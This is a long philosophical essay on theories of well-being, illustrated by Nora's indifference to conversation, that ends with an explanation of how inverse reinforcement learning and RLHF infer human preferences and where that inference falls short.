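Objective list theorists say that conversation is good and that Nora has failed to see it. On their view, some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, and their goodness is the right reason to want them. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. The evening when Nora finally understands why her sister left her husband involves both a loving relationship and meaningful knowledge. So Nora has a reason to want evenings like it even while she is indifferent to them, and her sister is right to want conversation because it is good.

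In 1989 Arneson still defined welfare as the satisfaction of corrected preferences, but he gradually changed his mind. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) traces the change partly to people whom injustice has damaged so badly that they would keep endorsing their narrow desires however clearly they thought. If their good depended on what they would want, their lives would lack nothing. Since the late 1990s Arneson has held that a person's attitudes are neither necessary nor sufficient for something to benefit her.

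### How much to want a good thing

Even if conversation is good for Nora, that doesn't settle how much she should want it. In *Desire Formation and Human Good*, Arneson considers two standards. One comes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks that we should love good things in proportion to their value, and that doing so is itself good. If understanding her sister is worth three times as much as growing beans, Nora should care about it three times as much. Under the other standard, effectiveness, a person should have whatever desires would lead her to the best life, whether or not she wants things in proportion to their value.

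Arneson's example of ballet and square dancing shows how the standards can conflict. Suppose ballet is the finer art, worth 9 to anyone who can take a real part in it, while square dancing is worth 3. A clumsy man lives in a town that has a square dance every Saturday and no ballet. By Hurka's standard, he should love ballet three times as much as square dancing. But if he has one chance in twenty of ever taking a real part in ballet, devoting himself to it has an expected value of 0.45, and he can have nearly all of the 3 from square dancing, so the effective desire is for square dancing.

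Arneson doubts that the man's lack of proportion is a fault. The man needn't have any false belief about ballet, and may agree that it is the greater art. A stronger passion for it would do him little good and would make his Saturdays less enjoyable. There are also far more good things than anyone has time to love, and a woman who tried to love them all in proportion to their value would probably never have enough time for any one of them to learn a skill like playing the cello.

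Still, effectiveness doesn't seem to be all that matters. If a man cares more about his stamp collection than about his son's life, something is wrong with him, even if the boy is never in danger and the difference never shows. It may be more plausible to require that our affections not be badly out of proportion to their objects than to require that each be proportionate.

The effective standard makes the friend's advice to Nora more cautious. However good conversation is, she should come to love it only if she has a fair chance of conversations worth having. The standard still favors desires that are easy to satisfy, but only among desires for worthwhile things. This is much easier to accept than advising her to take the pill that would have her counting grass.

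### Goods that a person must also care about

Hybrid theorists agree that conversation is worthwhile, but think it benefits Nora only if she responds to it in the right way. They disagree about what that response is. Robert Adams holds that a person's good consists in enjoying what is excellent. Stephen Darwall thinks she must appreciate the worth of what she is doing and enjoy it because of that appreciation. Ronald Dworkin thinks she must endorse it. *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (Arneson 1999) quotes a passage in which Parfit suggested a similar combination. Knowledge and love have no value for a person if they give her no pleasure at all, and pleasure in worthless things has no value for her either. What is good for her is "to have both".

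Arneson tests such theories on a scientist who could lead either of two lives. We can fill in the details so that the theories give different advice. In one life she makes major discoveries and believes they are important, but finds the work dreary throughout. In the other she makes small, sound contributions to a field she loves.

On a pure objective list theory, the first life is better for her if the discoveries are important enough to outweigh the lost enjoyment. Dworkin can also count the discoveries as good for her, because she endorses them. Adams and Darwall can't, because she doesn't enjoy the work, so they would favor the smaller field. But both could add that if she can learn to love the important work, she should. A hybrid theorist would say the same to Nora about conversation. It does little for her now, but it is worth coming to enjoy, and it would benefit her once she enjoyed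 it.

Arneson rejects the view that nothing can be good for a person unless she approves of it, because her reasons for withholding approval may be terrible. In his example, Samantha has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value because of a silly aesthetic theory she has never thought through. Arneson thinks the achievement is good for her anyway, though he grants that she would be better off if she took some satisfaction in it.

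If Samantha loved writing the poem, it seems too harsh to say that literature gained something and she didn't. Adams can then agree with Arneson that she benefited. The example counts mainly against Dworkin's view. Hurka distinguishes the strong claim that nothing has value in a person's life unless she endorses it from the weak claim that nothing can have its full value unless she does. The weak claim fits Samantha's case well, and Nora's polite exchanges too.

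### Weighting desires by what they are worth

*The Desire Machine* offers a way to keep the desire theorist's sum while letting desires be better or worse. Fear is fitting if the thing feared could harm you, and belief is fitting if what you believe is true. The essay argues that desires are similar, because to want something is to represent it as good. A desire is fitting if its object merits being desired, and a satisfied desire adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting it is. If we keep a place for the strength of each desire, the sum becomes:

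W = f₁s₁x₁ + f₂s₂x₂ + … + fₙsₙxₙ

Each f is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the object merits desire, and s is still the desire's strength. Now x is 1 if the person gets what she wants and 0 if she doesn't, because the essay's sum includes only satisfied desires.

The formula handles the grass-counting pill well. Nora's chess ambition had a strength of 10 and a 40% chance of success. If becoming a chess master has a merit of 0.7, the ambition has an expected worth of 0.7 × 10 × 0.4, or 2.8. Her new desire to count grass would have a strength of 6 and be certain to succeed, but if counting grass has a merit of only 0.05, the desire's expected worth is 0.3. The pill would be a good idea only if that desire had a strength above 56. The friend can now also explain why Nora should come to love conversation and not roof tiles, since conversation has the higher f.

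The essay uses the same reasoning to reject the machine that makes a person want everything that actually happens. Suppose that outside the machine Nora's sister is well (strength 10 × merit 0.9 = 9) and her garden is thriving (5 × 0.6 = 3), but she never becomes a chess master. Her total is 12. Inside the machine she stops trying to do anything, so the garden goes to weeds. She now wants the weeds, and she wants every pothole in the county to be where it is, but neither desire is merited, so they add nothing and her total falls to 9.

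However, this result depends on the potholes counting for nothing. If a thousand such desires had a strength of 1 and merited just 0.01 each, they would add 10, and life in the machine would score 19 against 12 outside. The essay allows that perhaps no desire is completely unfitting, which threatens the result. Life in the machine also scores higher if frustrated desires count against a person, as they did in the original sum. Her failed chess ambition then subtracts 7 outside the machine, leaving her with 5, but she keeps her 9 inside because none of her desires are frustrated there.

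A defender could repair the formula by letting f fall below zero for desires whose objects are bad. The machine would make Nora want all the world's injustice, and on the essay's view, satisfying that desire already could not do her any good. If satisfying it made her worse off, the machine would probably again be the worse option for her, though how badly off it left her would depend on how much injustice there was.

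On this proposal, a person benefits from a thing only if she wants it, but how much she benefits depends partly on something other than her desires. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, take subjectivism to require that attitudes can make things good for a person even when their objects don't warrant them. By that test, the proposal stays partly subjective only if unwarranted desires still count for a little, and counting them is what made the pothole example a problem again.

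Some desires also don't seem to represent their objects as good. A man trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette badly without seeing anything good about it. The comparison with fear and belief makes it plausible that some desires can be mistaken, but it doesn't show that all of them answer to a standard.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good might in no way engage him. Fanciullo observes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers find something true in this remark but hardly agree on what it requires. Conversation does not meet the requirement if a good must engage Nora as she is now, but it may well do so if a good only has to be capable of engaging her once she has tried it.

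Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, uses cases of the second kind to defend the objective list. Many shy people don't want friends until someone persuades them to try making some, and then find that friends make their lives better. Reichlin takes this to show that friendship was valuable before they wanted it. A proactive desire theorist will say that they acquired a new desire and satisfied it, so the case doesn't decide between the two views.

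The hard case is one where Nora spends a year of evenings with her sister and is as bored at the end as at the beginning. An objective list theorist can give Scanlon's answer about the misanthrope, that someone who doesn't care about friendship doesn't have it. But someone can have knowledge without caring about it. If Nora now understands her sister but doesn't care, a pure objective list theorist has to say that the understanding is still good for her.

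Alwood argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory of well-being must allow that people can be alienated from their own good, and that a sophisticated objectivist can accept this. Theories based on corrected preferences clearly allow it, because the actual Nora may not care what her informed counterpart wants for her. But theories differ in how much alienation they allow. One that counts only what a person is now genuinely attracted to allows very little, and some people will think this advantage outweighs its drawbacks.

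Another answer makes value relative to the person. *The Desire Machine* points out that dog food merits a dog's desire and not its owner's, so what is worth wanting can depend on who someone is without depending on what they happen to want. Whether conversation merits Nora's desire then depends on which facts about her matter. Reichlin appeals to human nature, and describes friendship as a relationship distinctive of inherently social animals. By that standard, the friend is right that Nora is missing something. If what matters is Nora's individual temperament, solitude may suit her as dog food suits the dog. Fitting the standard more closely to her temperament gives her less reason to complain of alienation, but it also gives the friend less basis for telling her that she is missing something.

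### How anyone knows what is on the list

A theorist who says that conversation merits 0.8 owes us some account of where the number came from. Objective list theorists usually rely on considered judgments about which lives are better. Reichlin thinks this leaves too much to intuition and proposes a test. Something belongs on the list if and only if:

1. most people want it most of the time;
2. most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand;
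3. the satisfaction it brings lasts;
4. people who have it without noticing can come to appreciate that it benefits them; and
5. they miss it deeply when they lose it.

Health does well on the last two tests. Healthy people seldom rejoice in their health, but they learn its value when they fall ill. Revenge does badly on the third because the satisfaction soon fades. Friendship passes all five tests, but cheesecake doesn't, because few people feel its loss deeply. Reichlin suspects that even pleasure as such may fail because it is generally too brief.

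For Reichlin, people's desires and satisfactions are evidence of value and don't create it. A hedonist will reply that if lasting satisfaction is the best evidence that friendship is good, perhaps the satisfaction is what's good about it. Reichlin answers that friendship also improves our lives when it means sharing a friend's grief, and that the void people feel when a friendship ends confirms this. That is a fair point about friendship, but the test gives doubtful results in other cases. Being admired by one's neighbors seems to pass. Advanced mathematics fails at the first step, although it may be one of the best things in the lives of the few people who love it. The test also relies on what most people come to welcome, so it provides only weak evidence about Nora, who is already unlike most people.

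The test also doesn't establish how much weight each good should get. Theorists disagree about whether religion, play and virtue even belong on the list, and nobody has a method for comparing the value of an evening's conversation with that of a row of beans. Nora's friend doesn't need such a method, because she only has to be right that conversation is worth more than counting roof tiles and that Nora could fit some in after the gardening. The choice is harder for a woman deciding between a research career and a large family. If there is no exact answer about which is worth more, she may have to decide by her own preference, and an objective list theorist can accept that.

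### Cheesecake, whisky and ice cream

Objective value is least plausible in matters of taste. In *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, Sobel (2019) defends the "Modest Claim" that in such matters, a person's liking one thing more than another helps give her a reason to choose it. Some people prefer Lagavulin to Talisker, or flannel pajamas to cotton ones, and nothing about whisky or flannel makes these preferences correct. The claim is modest because someone can accept it and still think that we all have reason to avoid agony, whatever we want. Sobel notes that many philosophers still reject it, including Arneson and Scanlon.

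An objectivist can reply that pleasure is on the list of objective goods and that some people get it from cheesecake. Sobel argues that this depends on what pleasure is. If it is a sensation that a person likes, then her liking it is what makes it good. If it is a particular feeling that is good whether or not she likes it, then she would benefit from having it even if she found it not at all agreeable. It is also hard to find one feeling common to a warm bath and winning a tense tennis match. Even Parfit, who insisted that desires never give us reasons, accepted that likings do, and that we have no reason to like the sensations we like.

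A bolder reply is that cheesecake is delicious in itself. On Elucidations' *Episode 134*, the philosopher Claire Kirwin defends this kind of realism about ice cream, and answers the worry about disagreement by saying that there can be experts in its flavor. An expert can taste things that others miss, but that doesn't settle which flavor she should prefer. Sobel considers a whisky drinker who is as well informed as the other experts but likes a different whisky from most of them, and he sees no reason why she should defer to the majority.

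It seems better for the objectivist to concede that the value of cheesecake is a matter of taste, while maintaining that conversation is worth wanting. Wall and Sobel take a related approach in *Hybrid Goods*, also from 2025, and argue that a single good, such as friendship, can have some value that comes from its objective features and some from attitudes those features don't warrant. Nora's friend could say that company is worth wanting, but that it is up to Nora whether she prefers her sister's confidences or a neighbor's views on slugs. This makes the theory less unified, and someone has to say where taste ends. Sobel doesn't draw a precise line, and thinks he needs only some clear cases.

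### Imposing a good life on people

If the friend is right about what is good for Nora, people may fear that the friend will feel entitled to make sure Nora gets it. The list leaves plenty of room for different lives, since a hermit who studies beetles and a mother of six can both have many of the things on it. But Arneson accepts that hard paternalism, overriding a person's judgment about her own good to benefit her, is defensible in principle. He would restrain it in practice because autonomy is valuable in itself, governments are not very capable, and such policies stigmatize people.

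*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that the list alone can't support this restraint. That seems right, since if autonomy is one good among several, enough of the others can outweigh it. A separate moral principle against interference would give firmer protection, but someone who, like Arneson, wants the state to be guided by promoting well-being can less easily appeal to it.

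The political philosopher Will Kymlicka builds the limit into the theory of well-being. He holds that a person's life goes better only if she is "leading it from the inside", by her own beliefs about value. This is the strong claim that Hurka distinguished, and Samantha's poem counts against it. Even without that claim, Nora has some protection, because she wouldn't gain much from dinners that the friend dragged her to. But this is an objection only to forcing her to go, not to hypnotizing her into loving conversation, because the evenings might then be excellent.

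The 2026 article proposes a compromise called conditional objectivism, on which something on the list contributes to a person's well-being unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. Samantha would presumably give up her aesthetic theory if she reflected on it a little, so her poem contributes to her well-being. Reflective Nora, who knew close friendship and chose quiet, may really have rejected conversation, in which case conversation would not be good for her.

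The difficulty is in the word "rationally". If rejecting something truly good is always irrational, the condition excludes nothing and so protects nobody. If a person can rationally reject a real good, then the people whose cases helped to change Arneson's mind might do so too. They would be thinking clearly and fully informed, yet reject freedom or education because of what others had done to them, and the theory would imply that they were missing nothing.

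## How a person can reason towards wanting something new

Suppose Nora takes her friend seriously and considers spending the next few years learning to love conversation. She will stay in the garden if she decides by what she wants today, but she will probably accept the next dinner invitation if she decides by what she would want afterwards. Someone who thinks that conversation is good whether or not Nora wants it can judge the idea on that basis. A desire theorist has only Nora's desires to go by, and her present desires conflict with the ones she would have later.

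### Present desires and later ones

*The Desire Machine* argues that almost any change looks like a mistake when judged by present desires. Some desires resist change more than others, though. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, suggests that many people want to be married only on the condition that they would still want it once they were. Ideals lack this condition, so someone who values honesty wants to be honest in twenty years even if he has stopped caring about it by then. If Nora's liking for quiet is conditional, like the desire to be married, she can lose it without regret. If she thinks a quiet life is a finer way to live, she will view becoming sociable much as an honest man views becoming a liar.

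Judging a change by the desires people have afterwards tends to be too lenient a test. In a 2014 book from Oxford University Press, the philosopher L.A. Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them. "I'd never go back, even if I could," they say, adding that a mere human can't understand. Their testimony is hard to rely on because becoming vampires may be what made them approve of it.

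*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a more painful example. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will come to love that particular child and prefer having had him to having had any other. She can predict that she would be glad she hadn't waited, but this seems a terrible reason not to wait. Pettigrew has also written about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed what they value.

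People don't always approve later of the choices that shaped their desires, though. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, wants to write a novel that would meet her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then regret having written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will regret not having done so.

### Making desires more coherent

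Perhaps Nora could start with her present desires and change them step by step so that they fit together better, instead of picking one moment to judge from. *The Desire Machine* lists some plausible rules for this. A person should not want both a thing and its opposite, or want what she knows to be impossible. She should want the means to her ends. She should not want something while wanting to be rid of that want. On the coherence account, a change of desire is rational if it brings her closer to reflective equilibrium, a state in which none of her desires are in tension.

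On this account, some people have a reason to take up conversation. If Nora wants her sister to have someone to confide in, and wishes she found the confidences less boring, learning to enjoy them would remove a conflict. The account also implies that she should refuse the desire machine, which would make her want everything that happens.

The essay makes three criticisms of the coherence account. The first is that when people try to make their beliefs coherent, new observations keep tying the result to the world, and it's unclear what would do this for desires. Dale Dorsey proposes using people's judgments, from experience, of how good their own lives are. The essay replies that each person has only one life to report on, and that a woman in the desire machine would call hers splendid.

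The reply about having only one life seems too strict. Nora could have dinner with her sister every week for a winter and compare that winter with the one before. But if she treats her enjoyment of those dinners as evidence, a desire theorist has to say what it is evidence of. He can say it shows what she would want if she kept having them, but then he is again judging the change by her later desires.

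The second criticism is that coherence is the wrong standard for many changes, such as growing up. Bad desires can also support one another. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. If Nora and her sister are both content with polite exchanges, Nora's desires contain no tension for conversation to resolve, so on this account she has no reason to change them.

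Third, the account separates what a person should do from how well off she would be, since it still counts life in the machine as better for her. The essay asks what, other than her own well-being, could make it prudent to refuse, particularly on a subjective theory. A defender could accept the separation, as Dorsey does when he denies that new satisfied desires give people reasons of self-interest. The defender could then explain when Nora should change, but not which change would do her the most good.

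### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

Paul doubts that Nora could know enough about her later life to judge it at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience may transform someone. It may teach her what something is like when she could not have learned this any other way, as a first taste of Vegemite does. It may also change her central preferences and plans. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both, and her main example is having a child. Cheesecake would give Nora a new taste but otherwise leave her much the same, while a close friendship might teach her what such a friendship is like and also change her central preferences and plans.

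According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul's preferred solution is to redescribe the choice. Nora doesn't know what the life of a close friend is like, so instead of asking whether she would like it, she can ask whether she wants to discover what it is like, even if she doesn't enjoy it.

This is good advice about cheesecake, because Nora can find out what it is like from one forkful. It is less helpful about friendship. She would also discover something by joining a submarine crew, so the value of discovery can't explain why her friend recommends conversation in particular. After a year of close friendship, she would know what it was like and would need a different reason to continue. And if she isn't curious, a theory that derives all reasons from desires can't establish that she ought to be.

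Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have been through the transformation. Amy Kind thinks that people with good imaginations can build on their experience of babysitting, step by step, to imagine parenthood. Nomy Arpaly also attributes the difficulty to poor imagination. Most of us have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but we could have worked that out without being giraffes. Similarly, Nora may be able to use the two or three talks she has enjoyed, perhaps with a neighbor about blight, to form some idea of what a friendship would be like.

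Other people's reports would help Nora less than one might expect, for a reason Sarah Moss illustrates with childbirth. Suppose that half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is unsure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding the experience miraculous is a half. Similarly, Nora doesn't know whether the Chicago commuters' average applies to her.

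Better information would not settle her choice. Even if she knew exactly how much she would love conversation in five years and how little she cares for it now, she would still have to decide how much each fact should count.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew came to this problem through his own struggle, over more than a decade, with whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, and he had watched some of them become parents and begin to value time with their children more. He concluded that a person in his position should treat himself as a group made up of his past, present and future selves, and choose on behalf of all of them.

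His method has three steps:

1. For each way things might turn out, write down how much each self values it, with all the numbers on one scale.
2. Give each self a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and take the weighted average.
3. Multiply each average by how likely that outcome is, in the opinion of the present self, and add up the results.

In symbols, the value of an option is

V = Σ P(s) × (α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ)

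where *s* is a way things might turn out if she takes the option, P(*s*) is its probability, each U is the value one self places on it, and each α is that self's weight. Paul's worry enters at the third step. If Nora isn't sure what she would come to value, she can treat this as she treats uncertainty about the weather, and give each possibility a probability.

Pettigrew counts only the present self's beliefs, because all the selves want true beliefs and none of them can complain if the present self uses the best evidence available. But the selves share no such aim in what they value, so a self whose values the others ignored would have a complaint.

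Even what a person used to want can count in deciding what to do now, though Richard Brandt thought it strange to give weight to what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who gave up time with her school friends to practice music and to study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and fell in love with particle physics, and she owes her university place partly to those years of work. He compares her to a young woman who gives some weight to the hopes of a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for her education. He thinks it reasonable for Blandine to give her earlier self some weight too, though he doesn't claim here that she must.

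The result can depend on how much detail a person uses to describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he first considers only two outcomes, becoming the parent of a girl called Sophie or not, and adopting her is worth 2 while not adopting is worth 1. When he also distinguishes between an introverted Sophie and an extroverted one, and lets his values shift as he learns which she is, adopting her is worth 0 with equal weights. His remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about.

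We can apply the method to Nora with invented numbers. She rates a solitary life at 8, and would still rate it at 8 after years of leading it. She rates a conversational life at 4 now but would rate it at 9 later, and she rates life after the desire machine at 0 now but would rate it at 10 later. For simplicity, we count only her present self, with weight *w*, and one later self, with weight 1 − *w*, and assume she is certain how each life would go.

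| Life | Now | Later | Weighted score | If *w* = 0.1 | If *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitude | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Conversation | 4 | 9 | 9 − 5*w* | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Desire machine | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*w* | 9 | 5 |

Conversation beats solitude if 9 − 5*w* is more than 8, and the machine beats solitude if 10 − 10*w* is more than 8. Both require *w* to be below 0.2, but at any such weight the machine also beats conversation. So if Nora gives her present self a weight below 0.2, she should enter the machine, and if she gives it more than 0.2, she should stay in the garden. At exactly 0.2 all three lives tie, so no weight puts conversation alone in first place.

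Other numbers would separate the two. If the machine horrifies Nora and she rates it at −10 now, its score becomes 10 − 20*w*, and conversation comes first when *w* is between about 0.07 and 0.2. But this ranking depends on her dislike of the machine, not on whether conversation is good. If the machine merely puzzled her, she would get the old result.

Pettigrew can separate them better because his weights can differ between possible futures. He suggests that people give more weight to selves they are closely connected to, for example through shared memories and values. A Nora who wanted every pothole to stay where it is would have little in common with the present Nora, who might give her a weight of 0.3. The machine would then score 3. A talkative Nora who still loved her sister and her beans might get a weight of 0.85, and conversation would score 8.25, just ahead of solitude.

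This matches how people think about their futures, since most of us care about remaining recognizably ourselves. But it favors whatever changes Nora least. A Nora who took up counting blades of grass and was otherwise the same might be even closer to the present Nora, and if she rated her life at 9, counting grass would rank above conversation. Pettigrew also finds few rational limits on how people set their weights, so Nora could probably give the pothole-lover full weight without being irrational by his standards.

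He considers the view that there is one correct set of values for all the selves to share, and rejects it as implausibly strong. Nora's friend can reject it too. She can think it's a mistake to value potholes above one's sister without thinking there is only one correct way to weigh sisters against beans. She could then leave some selves out of the average, or give them less weight, because of what they value.

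Bykvist's proposal resembles Pettigrew's but gives Nora's present opinion no special role. On his view, one life is better for her than another if she would favor the first while leading it more than she would favor the second while leading that one. What she would think of either life while leading the other doesn't matter.

One of Bykvist's cases, adapted to Nora, shows why. If she lived alone, she would be indifferent to solitude (0) and would mildly dislike the idea of company (−2). If she lived among friends, she would like her life (6) but think that solitude would have been even better (8). She would therefore prefer the solitary life whichever one she led. But Bykvist compares how much she would like each life while living it, which is 0 for the solitary life and 6 for the sociable one, so he counts the sociable life as better for her.

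That seems right, and it shows that even a preference Nora would have in either life can be a poor guide to which life is better for her. But with the numbers in the table, Bykvist's test gives solitude 8, conversation 9 and the machine 10, so the machine ranks highest. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and says that his model doesn't deal with the creation of new desires. He also states his conclusion for lives that are objectively equally desirable. Someone who made that a firm condition could exclude the machine from the comparison, but only by relying on objective value.

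### Acting for a value one only partly grasps

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Agnes Callard's book of that name, Callard is interested in the long period when a person works at coming to care about something, an activity she calls aspiration. She rejects the picture of choice used so far, in which Nora chooses between finished lives as if she could decide to be a lover of conversation and wait for it to happen.

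Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains this kind of reasoning through Callard's example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her to love music for its own sake. She doesn't yet love it that way. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get to the end of a symphony.

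In the same way, Nora could aspire to value conversation. She might ask her sister a question, make herself listen to the whole answer, and then reward herself with an hour of reading seed catalogs. If she only wanted a promotion, she would gladly learn to fake an interest, but faking would not satisfy her as an aspirant because she is trying to find out what her sister already values about these evenings.

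Callard thinks that ordinary accounts of reasons can't explain what Jane is doing. If Jane listens for the grade, she is no different from Brad. If she listens because music is valuable in itself, she is claiming a love of music that she doesn't yet have. She doesn't simply have both reasons either, since that would make her a music lover who happens to need the credit. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a single reason of a special kind, a "proleptic" reason, which appeals to the person she is now and also reflects the person she is trying to become.

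Katsafanas isn't convinced that this calls for a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. As he kept at it, running got easier, he noticed more in it to enjoy, and he came to love it for its own sake. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to go for a run, and those reasons changed as he did. He also thinks people often act with only a rough idea of what they are after. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she wants to know why, and he thinks either reason is enough.

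*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, objects instead that Callard's aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. This seems true of some students on their way to a concert, but less true of Jane, who at least wants to love music. Nora would need some such desire too, or her weekly dinners would be only a means of changing her.

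Katsafanas's account suits a desire theorist well, since it uses only desires that a person has at the time. The desire theorist can accept Callard's only if he can state it without objective value, and there is a good case that he can't. Jane partly grasps the value of music and is trying to grasp it better. But if her later love of music will make it valuable to her, there is no value yet for her to have partly grasped. She would just be acquiring a taste, as she might for olives, and any better understanding of music she gained would be the kind a musicologist could have without caring for it.

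A desire theorist can answer that Jane has plenty to learn apart from whether music is good. She doesn't know what her teacher hears in a slow movement, or what it is like to be absorbed in one. She can learn these things gradually, and may come to want more of them as she does. Her early sense that music is worth the effort would then be a guess about what she will come to love, and her later love would make the guess true.

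Callard's examples fit both answers. As Katsafanas observes, her aspirants all pursue things that other people already value, so they have models to follow. Both sides can explain how Jane learns from a teacher who loves music. One says the teacher helps her see what is good about music, and the other says he helps her acquire his taste.

A better test would be an aspirant who comes to love something that seems worthless. Suppose Nora joins a society of people who count roof tiles. They talk of satisfactions that a beginner can't appreciate, and she has a dim sense of what they mean. She works at it for three years, rewarding herself with chocolate, and ends up devoted to tiles and eloquent about them. She has no false beliefs about tiles, herself or what else she might have done. Aspiration requires objective value if she has nevertheless failed to learn what she set out to learn, because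 there was nothing there worth loving, but not if she has succeeded exactly as Jane has.

The desire theorist will say that the tile-counter has succeeded, and that people who disagree are snobs about tiles. To refute this, a critic would have to identify something Jane understands about music, beyond what it is like and how much she loves it, that has no counterpart in what the tile-counter understands about tiles. Nora's sister could try this with conversation. She could say that Nora learned she had been wrong about her sister for years on the night her sister explained why she left her husband. The desire theorist would agree, but would ask why this was worth knowing if Nora didn't care.

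## What a machine learns when it infers preferences

A machine can't give Nora what she wants until it has some idea of what that is. It could ask her, but nobody can answer questions about everything, and few people can put numbers on what they care about. So engineers also rely on what people do. In preference learning, a machine infers a numerical score for each outcome from a record of someone's behavior, then tries to bring about outcomes with high scores.

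Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced one version, inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a "reward", a number for each result, and a program learns by trial and error how to earn as much of it as possible. For chess the reward is easy to write down, since a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It is much harder to write one down for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and looks for the reward:

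1. Describe the situations a person may be in, what she can do in each, and where each action is likely to lead.
2. Guess a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation.
3. Work out how someone trying to maximize that reward over time would behave.
4. Compare this with what the person did, and adjust the guess until the two match as well as possible.

Economists independently developed a very similar method, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 percent better by the project's own measure. Route choice suits the method because most drivers know where they want to go and care about the route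 mainly as a way to get there.

### Nine evenings in ten

Developers of language models often use comparisons instead. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program learns to score answers, and the developers then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

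P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two options, and P is the probability that the person picks a. P is one half when the scores are equal and rises toward 1 as a's lead over b grows. The formula describes someone who usually picks the option she prefers but sometimes picks the other by mistake.

Suppose Nora chooses between television and conversation each evening, and picks television nine times in ten. According to the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.9 to 0.1, equals e raised to the gap between the scores, so the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

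This number is only the gap between two scores. Scores of 2.2 for television and 0 for conversation fit Nora's choices, but so do 102.2 and 100, or −1 and −3.2. So the machine has learned that television scores higher, but not whether conversation would do her any good. The size of the gap also depends on how reliably engineers assume people choose what they prefer. They represent this with a number β that multiplies the gap in the formula, so the inferred gap is ln 9 divided by β. The gap is 1.1 if β is 2 and 4.4 if β is 0.5. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that engineers usually hold β fixed, and proposes lowering it where biases are likely to distort people's judgment. To do that, engineers need some idea of where those distortions occur.

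Four different women could have produced Nora's record. The first has hardly ever tried conversation. The second would love to talk to people but is shy. The third grew up among people who seldom spoke, and adapted by losing interest in company. The fourth has had many good conversations and judged them worthless. The formula gives all four a gap of 2.2. Yet better information might change the first woman's mind, the second already wants the conversation she avoids, and philosophers disagree about how much the third woman's preference should count.

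Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, criticizes economists' notion of preference as a black box that describes what a person chooses but leaves out her reasons, her inner conflicts and whether she likes what she gets. In one psychological test, three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they know they will receive the treats on the other tray. A machine that inferred their preferences from their choices alone would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

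### What more observation can show

A longer or more varied record would help with some of these cases. The first woman may choose differently after a few pleasant dinners. The shy one may write long messages to her sister, whereas the fourth woman probably would not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer what people want while they are still finding out. Earlier methods that allowed for mistakes and uncertainty usually assumed that a person's way of choosing stayed fixed.

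But some differences never show up in a person's choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simplified user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from how they turn out. Suppose television pleases Nora on 80 percent of evenings and conversation on 60 percent, but she is so gloomy that only half of her pleasant evenings register with her as pleasant. She will then choose exactly like a cheerful woman whose true rates are 40 and 30 percent, provided both start with the same beliefs and turn their beliefs into choices in the same way. A machine that observes only their choices can't distinguish the two women, however long it observes them. It could if it also had data on how pleasant the evenings really were, but that is close to what it is meant to infer.

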